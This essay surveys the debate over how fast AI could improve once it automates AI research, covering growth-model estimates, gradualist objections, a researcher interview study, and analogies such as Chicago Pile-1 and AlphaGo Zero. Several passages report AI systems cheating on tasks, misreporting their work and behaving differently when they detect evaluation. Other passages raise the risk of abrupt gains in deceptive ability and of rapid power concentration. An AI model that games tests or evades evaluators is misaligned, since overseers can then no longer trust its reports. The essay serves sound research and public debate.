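| All ten doublings | 22 months | 30 months | 50 months |

The differences are smaller than the word "explosion" suggests. When r is 1.2, a thousandfold improvement in software only doubles the pace of progress. Efficiency still becomes infinite in the equation after about 45 months, but for most of that time an observer would see fast growth getting somewhat faster. When r is 0.8, progress slows but still produces a thousandfold improvement in just over four years.

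How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings take 26 months instead of 22. So an estimate of r can show whether progress would accelerate, but not how long the acceleration would take to matter.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because greater efficiency produces more copies of the same AI researcher rather than cleverer ones. He considers the model something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

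He also shows that progress can accelerate indefinitely without reaching infinity in finite time. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but this is because the model raises A to a power. If dA/dt = A log A instead, a system that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, and it keeps accelerating but remains finite at every later date. Measurements of AI research aren't precise enough to distinguish these curves, so the infinity in the standard model is weak evidence about how a real takeoff would end.

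### Simulating progress after full automation

The example above began with progress at roughly its recent pace. But full automation could make research much faster immediately, because there would be so many more researchers. Davidson and Tom Houlden included this effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works.

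The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases the company's research labour 900-fold. The simulation holds computing power constant and assumes that nobody pauses to check the AI's work, make it safe or assess legal risks.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so they assume that labour accounts for only half of software progress. In the notation above, this means replacing λ with λα, where α is 0.5. They also set a ceiling on how good software can get, because a human-level mind will always need some minimum amount of computing power. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero.

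The simulation takes four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding researchers in parallel (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up was estimated by several rough methods. Five AI researchers estimated, on average, that overall AI progress would be about five times as fast, which corresponds to about ten times for software. In the growth model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of fifteen times. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't make researchers get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight times,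 partly because weaker AI will already have found the easier improvements.

Their estimate of the ceiling involves the most guesswork. They estimated that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would need 10²⁸ to train. Software would then have to become about 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning. They thought efficiency could rise much further, because the brain sees relatively little data and much of what it learns is irrelevant to AI research. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the total room for improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten. The largest gain in training efficiency they found in the historical data was two factors of ten, over three years.

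For each run, they drew the four inputs at random from these ranges and calculated successive doublings of software. The table gives the share of runs in which progress was at least this fast.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They rounded the one-year results to 60% and 20%. A year's worth of progress means the progress that better software and more computing power together would produce in a year at recent rates. ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 model about three years after that, so in most runs at least one jump of that size would happen within a year.

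The feedback loop has little net effect on the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden credited software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve this in a year, and under their assumptions the chance of an initial speed-up of at least six is about 60%. Ten years of AI progress in a year would require a constant twentyfold speed-up, and the chance of starting at least that fast is about 17%. Both figures are close to the simulated ones, so acceleration in some runs and slowing in others must roughly cancel out. The feedback matters more over four months. Three years of AI progress in that time would require a constant 18-fold speed-up, and the chance of starting at least that fast is about 21%, but that much progress occurred in 41% of runs.

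Automating AI research could therefore be dangerous even if r is below 1. If the initial speed-up is large enough, years of progress could happen within one year before progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI hardly changed the results. When they modelled AI speeding up research gradually before full automation, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year nearly doubled, to 32%. They attributed this to the more aggressive inputs they used in that version. Three years of progress in one year remained somewhat more likely than not.

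They wrote that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The model represents AI capability as a single quantity and does not describe how AI would improve software. It assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility that a new kind of AI learns far better, or that current methods stop working soon after full automation. It also assumes constant computing power, which is conservative because companies would probably keep buying chips. They were most confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a fundamental change in methods.

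### The September 2026 assessment

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) concluded that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, possibly all of it, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could trigger an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson is also an author and the mathematics is similar, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work. It does show that people at the leading companies and prominent academics agree that the possibility is serious.

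They cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In 2023 Davidson also considered measuring takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of AI research, and he gave a 30% chance that full automation would follow within three years. The 26% and 20% figures measure different things, but if they are even roughly comparable, takeoff by that definition may have begun. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They also note that current systems cheat on some tasks, misreport their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

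They argue that AI expands the research workforce, which then builds better AI, which expands the workforce again. To estimate the first expansion, they divided the amount of text OpenAI's computers could generate in a day, about 10¹³ tokens (a token is a word or part of one), by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The result is about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at leading companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers.

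They identified four sources of friction that could stop the second part from working. New ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more. For the first source, they relied on estimates of r from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They called the evidence on computing power mixed. For tasks that resist automation, they had only a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this obstacle. They found no direct evidence on steps that take time.

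Data may be less of a constraint in AI research than elsewhere. The supply of text on the internet will soon grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace. But in mathematics and programming, AI can learn from its own attempts because it can check the answers. An AI that changes a training method can also find out quickly whether the change helped, whereas in biology it might have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

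The paper's supplement includes a worked estimate based on the growth model. Averaging the results for the three research areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

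This calculation is very sensitive to λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but in the model as Ord describes it, λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If r stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast when λ is 1, and about 37 months when λ is 0.6. The supplement's estimate also leaves out the initial speed-up from adding millions of researchers, which would shorten all these times. With Forethought's median speed-up of eight, the original nine doublings would take about two months.

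Chan and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Nobody knows how best to measure software quality. The estimates of r use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently models run after training. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some improvements attributed to better software may have worked only because of that growth, which would make the estimates of r too high. Leaving out improvements made after the main training run would make them too low. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues thought that AI's contribution to research productivity was still below the level needed to trigger an explosion, but probably approaching it.

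If a fast takeoff did begin, they expected defences to fall behind threats in some fields. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. In computer security, however, attack and defence might speed up together. They also worried that human researchers would lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems as AI took over their work. Another worry was that a company or country with a small lead could quickly gain overwhelming power.

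They acknowledged that all of this might happen more slowly. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed them in general, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments and supply chains. But legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them now and activate them as evidence comes in. The first step they propose is getting better information about how far AI companies have automated their own research.

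## The view that progress would stay gradual

People who expect gradual progress think that slow experiments, supply chains and the other sources of friction Chan and colleagues describe would limit its speed, however good AI became at research. They can still think that AI is powerful and important. Several compare it to electricity or the industrial revolution, which took decades to change how people lived.

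### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson defended an early version of this view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI to arrive gradually, as agriculture and industry did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view that different people invent and improve different technologies over decades or centuries, each building on others' inventions. For example, mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

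Hanson thought capability consists of many separate pieces. If a system depends equally on a hundred of them, doubling the quality of one improves the whole by about 1%. The firm that made this improvement would still need the other ninety-nine, which other firms would be working on. A project could pull far ahead of all others only if it improved nearly all the pieces itself, faster than the rest of the economy combined.

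Yudkowsky doubted that the rest of the world would be such strong competition. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, with four chess masters leading them. One game is little evidence, though, and companies and scientists have better ways to divide up work than players who must agree on a single move.

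Language models are mixed evidence for Hanson's view. One model can write code, translate and summarise legal documents, and more training tends to improve all of these skills together, which doesn't fit well with the idea that intelligence is made of many separate pieces. But several companies have built leading models, and none has kept a lasting lead.

Progress that is gradual in Hanson's sense could still be very fast. His analysis of growth modes divides economic history into foraging, farming and industry, each growing much faster than the one before. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* reads the record similarly and suggests that acceleration on the scale people predict from AI may be something of a historical norm. Hanson allows for another mode, much faster than industry, with growth shared across the whole economy. In 2008, world output was doubling every fifteen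 years. If a new mode made growth fifteen times faster, output would double every year.

Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and we can't infer from either what would cause a third. But the analysis shows that someone can expect explosive growth and still doubt that one AI project would cause it. That person would worry less about a single company seizing power and more about laws and safety rules falling behind the whole economy at once.

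### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, objected to the very idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). He criticised the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve indefinitely without changing anything around it, and argued that what an intelligent being can do also depends on its body, its upbringing and the culture it lives in.

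He asked readers to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean, and questioned whether it would survive more than a few days. He also considered a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. He reasoned that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve major problems that no one else can, but they don't.

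In Chollet's view, a whole civilisation designs AI, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and the internet. People have long used these tools to build better tools, and he thought smarter AI would continue this process without changing its character. He gave other examples of systems that improve themselves without explosive growth, such as manufacturing robots that help make better manufacturing robots, and investors who can earn more as they gain more money. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but he doesn't expect explosive progress, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

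His main evidence was the history of science. In a 2012 essay he had argued that scientific progress has been linear even though the resources people devote to it have grown exponentially. He wrote in 2017 that physics arguably advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than it had in 1920. One reason he gave was that researchers have more to learn as knowledge grows, so they train longer and specialise more narrowly.

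Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so calling its progress linear is partly a judgement about which discoveries matter. Even if Chollet is right about the past, AI could still change the pace. Steady progress from exponentially growing effort suggests that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. If research effort had been doubling every twenty years and AI made it double every year, the same pattern would make progress twenty times as fast for as long as effort kept growing at that rate.

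Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to hold back a single AI. He noted that world output has grown exponentially for a long time, although Chollet claimed that such systems cannot do so in practice. He also thought Chollet's argument would prove too much, because chimpanzees depend on their environment as well, and this did not prevent humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He considered differences between people weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, because even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's.

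Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He suggested that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would have to settle for smaller, quicker experiments. That would lose 95% of the possible speed-up, but a year's progress would still take only about a week. The figure of 50 is a guess, but the example shows how a real bottleneck can still leave room for a fast takeoff.

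Yudkowsky's other example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He saw no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. One possible reason it couldn't is that a Go program gets a win or a loss as feedback at the end of every game, whereas feedback in much of science is far slower.

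### Invention and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University accept that AI may keep improving quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is about what happens after a lab builds something. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

They took their framework from research on earlier technologies, which separates invention from the products that use it and from the gradual spread of those products. For AI they distinguish four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software engineering:

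- Methods and capabilities: language models get better at writing code.
- Products: companies build coding agents, which make those abilities useful to programmers.
- Early adoption: programmers experiment and work out which ways of using the agents produce dependable software.
- Adaptation: firms and whole industries reorganise around the technology. For instance, organisations might stop buying standard software and have AI write their own.

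These stages move at different speeds. Capabilities are improving rapidly, but Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop an arrangement that worked well, in which owners sent power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to write new labour laws.

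Writing code faster has a limited effect for similar reasons. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, the job would go only one and a half times as fast.

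Unreliable agents are also hard to use. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might do the same 70% correctly every time, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that agent benchmarks did not distinguish between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen dramatically.

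In September 2025, their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay. It gives examples of slow adoption unrelated to the technology's capabilities. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until OpenAI made the product switch to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

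Narayanan and Kapoor think people have more control than fast-takeoff scenarios suggest. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when someone deploys it, which gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to intervene. They also favour resilience, the ability to respond to unforeseen problems, over trying to predict and prevent every harm.

This makes their view hard to test with the usual evidence. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone believes it. Rapid change in the economy would count against it, but that evidence might come late. They acknowledged that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

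### Narayanan's position in 2026

Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He reached much the same conclusion but was more open to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it and that their framework would hold even if it happened. In the keynote, he called it "achievable in the lab" and said that the framework was correct unless and until there was a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause.

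Part of this change may come from the loose meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Narayanan pointed out that a company could claim it if its AI generated many small changes to a model, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. He compared this to methods researchers have long used. At the other extreme, AI would have to replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He thinks AI is much better at tasks whose results it can check, so he expects near-term self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient but not much more creative. He described his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that need testing.

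This concession is larger than it might appear, because efficiency drives the feedback loop in the growth model for software. If AI can greatly improve efficiency, the remaining disagreement is about how much a vast number of AI researchers could achieve without human creativity and judgement.

Narayanan also denied that recursive self-improvement would automatically lead to humanlike AI, rapid economic change or superintelligence. For example, a superintelligence trying to cure cancer would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Other tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them.

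In other tasks, Narayanan argued, knowledge and tools limit people more than biology does. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. He thinks people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone, though this would take deliberate effort and new policies. Staying ahead would be much harder if AI worked so quickly that a company would lose its lead by waiting for a person, and Narayanan's examples of slow change don't settle whether that will happen.

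### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks were.

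Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. They disagreed about how hard these advances would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that the path was clear and that a series of small improvements would be enough. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that transform a field, partly because such ideas are hard to recognise in advance.

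The division between academics and company researchers was not complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and a researcher at a leading company expected the change to be gradual rather than sudden.

Participants offered several explanations for the difference. Those inside the companies had watched AI overcome one objection after another, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Where the participants work therefore doesn't show which group is right.

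Participants who doubted explosive growth were not necessarily less worried. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons for doubting it, yet 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

The study is better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 participants through papers on self-improvement or contacts from an AI safety research programme. One person devised the categories for the answers, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place about a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which might have changed some participants' minds.

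### Whether slow adoption would slow AI research

The best reply to the argument from slow adoption is that an AI company can use its new systems in its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to adopt them. Software research is mostly digital, and the company can be the first to use what it builds. Factories had to rebuild around electricity, which other people had invented, so their history is a much weaker guide to a technology that its inventors can use to improve it.

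In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast takeoff in which AI that has fully automated AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. That AI then takes months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

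Cotra thinks many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. Even in what she calls a slow takeoff, the world would become unrecognisable only a few years after science was automated. In that scenario, the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, so people outside the AI companies would see physical changes before AI had fully automated science.

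The gradual view withstands the reply best in its account of the wider economy. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik accepts that models will get better and that AI is already helping to improve them, but suspects that better capabilities will not remove many of the barriers to wider social and economic change. A hospital still has to change its procedures, and a new drug still has to go through trials. Someone who expects superintelligence could answer that it would find ways around these obstacles, for instance by predicting a drug's effects so well that doctors needed less testing. Nobody has evidence either way about a system so far beyond existing ones. Yudkowsky rightly warned that even if a limit exists, it may not be low.

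The argument about judgement also still holds, because it applies inside the laboratory. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, a company could have millions of AI researchers and still have to wait for a few people to decide which experiments were worth running.

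Slow adoption could hold back AI laboratories in another way if AI needs real-world experience to become generally capable. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that nobody can develop human-level AI in an "ivory tower". Much of what doctors and lawyers know comes from practice and isn't written down, so AI might have to work alongside them to learn it. This would delay AI that can do every job, but it might not delay AI research much, since AI companies do that work themselves.

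Hanson's expectation that progress would spread between firms depends partly on whether companies share their best systems. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear prediction, half thought companies would use AI capable of speeding up AI research only internally, and a fifth expected them to release it publicly. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25.) The most common reason for expecting internal use was that a public release would help competitors. Another was limited computing power, since a company cannot use the same chips for its customers and its own research at the same time.

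Companies might also be unable to keep such a lead for long. In ten interviews, participants said that companies need revenue and investment, which would push them to release their systems. In three, they thought that knowledge would spread anyway as employees changed jobs, spies stole secrets and other laboratories made the same discoveries. A company whose progress sped up sharply might gain a large advantage before any of this happened, so Hanson's argument is weakest for a very short takeoff.

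Internal use also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that there will be many chances to intervene. A company that uses AI for its own research has deployed it, but regulators and customers may not know. Some dangers also require very little adoption. A firm might take years to fit AI into its accounting, while a criminal with access to an AI that is good at hacking could use it the same day. The time available to prepare for such dangers depends on how quickly AI improves in the laboratory and who gets access to it, even if the rest of the economy takes decades to adapt.

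## The analogies used in the debate and what they assume

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so people argue from things they think resemble one. Hanson compares it with earlier changes in how fast the world economy grew, and Narayanan compares it with the electrification of factories. People who expect a fast takeoff more often mention a nuclear pile, the evolution of the human brain or a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A comparison helps only if the two cases share the feature that matters, and the person making it often doesn't say what that feature is.

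### The nuclear chain reaction

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show that a very regular process can change its behaviour abruptly. A team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and the reproduction factor, k, is the average number of these neutrons that split other atoms.

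A few uranium atoms are always splitting by themselves. If k is 0.5, each of these fissions leads on average to half a fission, then a quarter, then an eighth, which makes two in total, including the first. The total is 1/(1 − k), which is 100 when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. The radioactivity is much higher near the threshold, but it still levels off. If k then increases by about a tenth of a per cent, to 1.0006, each generation of fissions is slightly larger than the last, and the radioactivity keeps rising until something lowers k.

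Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, a little at a time. The neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off. Eventually Fermi announced that the next twelve inches would make it climb without levelling off, and it did. With k at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and grew about 16,000-fold before he shut it down.

The reaction grew this slowly because of delayed neutrons. In a pile of this kind, most neutrons cause another fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, a reaction with k at 1.0006 would double in little more than a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear later, when fragments of the split atoms decay, after an average delay of about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations from 0.001 seconds to about 0.085, so doubling takes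 about 100 seconds, which is long enough for people to move a control rod.

The delay stops helping if k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%, because the immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction without the late ones. At a k of 1.02, the reaction would double about twenty times a second. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that little more than half a per cent separates a useful reactor from one that explodes. Some research reactors pass this point on purpose for a fraction of a second without exploding, because their fuel becomes less reactive as it heats up, which ends the surge.

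The equivalent of delayed neutrons in AI research would have to be a slow step that the feedback loop depends on. Candidates include training runs that last months, experiments that wait for computing power, and decisions that companies leave to people. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system leads to 1.1 further improvements, 0.8 of them through quick changes that take a day and 0.3 through training runs that take three months. The quick changes alone could not sustain growth, so the pace of improvement would grow by only about half every three months. If better AI raised the number of improvements made through quick changes from 0.8 to 1.1, the pace would double every week, however long the training runs took.

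Delayed neutrons are a fixed property of uranium, but the delays in AI development could shrink. AI might find faster ways to train models, and a company in a race might stop waiting for human approval. Governments or companies could also add delays deliberately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions limits on how much capability may increase in a month, and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. These would work like delayed neutrons only if nobody could get round them.

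Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy is inexact. A programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so a self-improving AI would not grow at the smooth, calculable rate of a pile. Another difference is that k in Fermi's pile depended on the uranium, the graphite and the position of the rods, and hardly at all on how many neutrons were present. In AI research, the systems produced would themselves affect k. Smarter systems could raise it as they improve, or they could use up the easy ideas and push it back below 1.

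People sometimes confuse this analogy with one to the invention of the atomic bomb, which was abrupt for a different reason. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. The jump occurred because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and there was no energy source in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The jump in explosive power is therefore not a reason to expect a jump in AI, though the behaviour of a single pile might be.

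### The evolution of human intelligence

In the usual argument from evolution, as *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes it, our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, yet within a geologically short time humans developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that we share about 95% of our genetic material with chimpanzees and that the two lines separated only a few million years ago. If such a small change to the brain gave humans so much power, a small change to an AI might give it a similar jump in power.

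He guessed that one improvement had led to another, not that evolution itself had sped up. Getting better at predicting other members of the group might have led to language, then to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit a rival. He called this a cascade. Each step differs in kind from the one before, which makes a cascade much harder to predict than a chain reaction.

Yudkowsky also drew on the growth of our ancestors' brains. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours one only if its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. In *New report*, his announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that the growth suggests extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because its wiring was improving. He did not treat this growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds.

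Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build technology. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because their ancestors gained little from being good at it. Comparing them with humans therefore doesn't show how progress would go if a designer were trying to improve that ability all along. AI developers will try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve fairly steadily.

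*Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests this reply by asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that makes their systems much more capable. If both are true, evolution missed easy improvements because they did little to help apes reproduce, while developers would make such improvements one at a time. But if developers can overlook a simple and powerful change for years, finding it late could still cause a jump in capabilities.

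Even if Christiano is right about usefulness, his argument covers only the abilities that developers aim for. In the same passage, he wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. AI companies try to make their models useful, but few try to make them better at deceiving testers. The ability to deceive could therefore increase abruptly while usefulness rose steadily, which matters to anyone preparing safeguards.

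Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. Animals learn far faster than their genes change, but most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could teach each other enough, knowledge accumulated over generations and human abilities grew much faster. AI training has no such barrier, because it changes the model directly and already uses what millions of people have written. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would repeat the leap, though something similar might happen if many copies of a system began to learn continuously from their work and share what they learned.

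### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero against Chollet, and this example has the advantage of being an actual AI. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the program, given only the rules of Go, started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The Go example shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point in the game. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and the program passed them in less than two days. *ASI existential risk* quotes Ke Jie, one of the best players in history, who called the slightly earlier AlphaGo Master a "God of Go". The essay treats this as a narrow example that gives an early hint of what more general systems might do.

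The three days AlphaGo Zero took to surpass human players were the length of one training run. DeepMind's researchers had taken two years to get there from an earlier AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in October 2015, and computer Go had progressed gradually for decades before that. People wrote AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, and the program did not invent a better one for its successor. Its rating rose steeply on the first day and much more slowly after that. It is therefore evidence that an AI can pass through the human range quickly, but not that recursive self-improvement would work.

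Go also gives unusually fast feedback, since AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 games a second. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, give fast feedback too. In others, researchers need a long training run to find out whether an idea worked.

### Factors of safety

The idea of a safety margin comes from engineering, where margins vary widely. American and European rules generally require a safety factor of 1.5 for airliners. If the most violent manoeuvre expected in service puts 2.5 times the load of level flight on a wing, the wing must bear 3.75 times the level-flight load for at least three seconds without breaking.

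Bridges often have larger safety factors. Washington Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be about six times as strong as necessary. During construction, he discovered that a contractor had been supplying faulty wire, much of which was already in the cables. Nobody had planned for fraud, but he calculated that the margin was large enough to keep the bridge safe, and he ordered about 150 extra wires for each cable.

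Aircraft manufacturers can't use a safety factor of six because the aircraft would be too heavy, so they have to know the loads and materials much better. They have decades of measurements from aircraft in service, and they bend a full-size wing in a test rig to see how much load it can bear. When Airbus tested the A380 in 2006, the wing broke just short of the required load, and Airbus strengthened it. Engineers can use a small safety factor when they have good measurements and can repeat the test after a failure.

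Tests of AI are less dependable. A wing bends the same way in a test rig as in the air, but an AI system can behave differently once people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) describes a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected what the doctor already suspected.

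Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and detect when someone is evaluating them, which makes it hard to tell how they would behave otherwise. Axios also reported that outside testers often share a single, usage-limited connection to a model and cannot finish thorough tests before its release.

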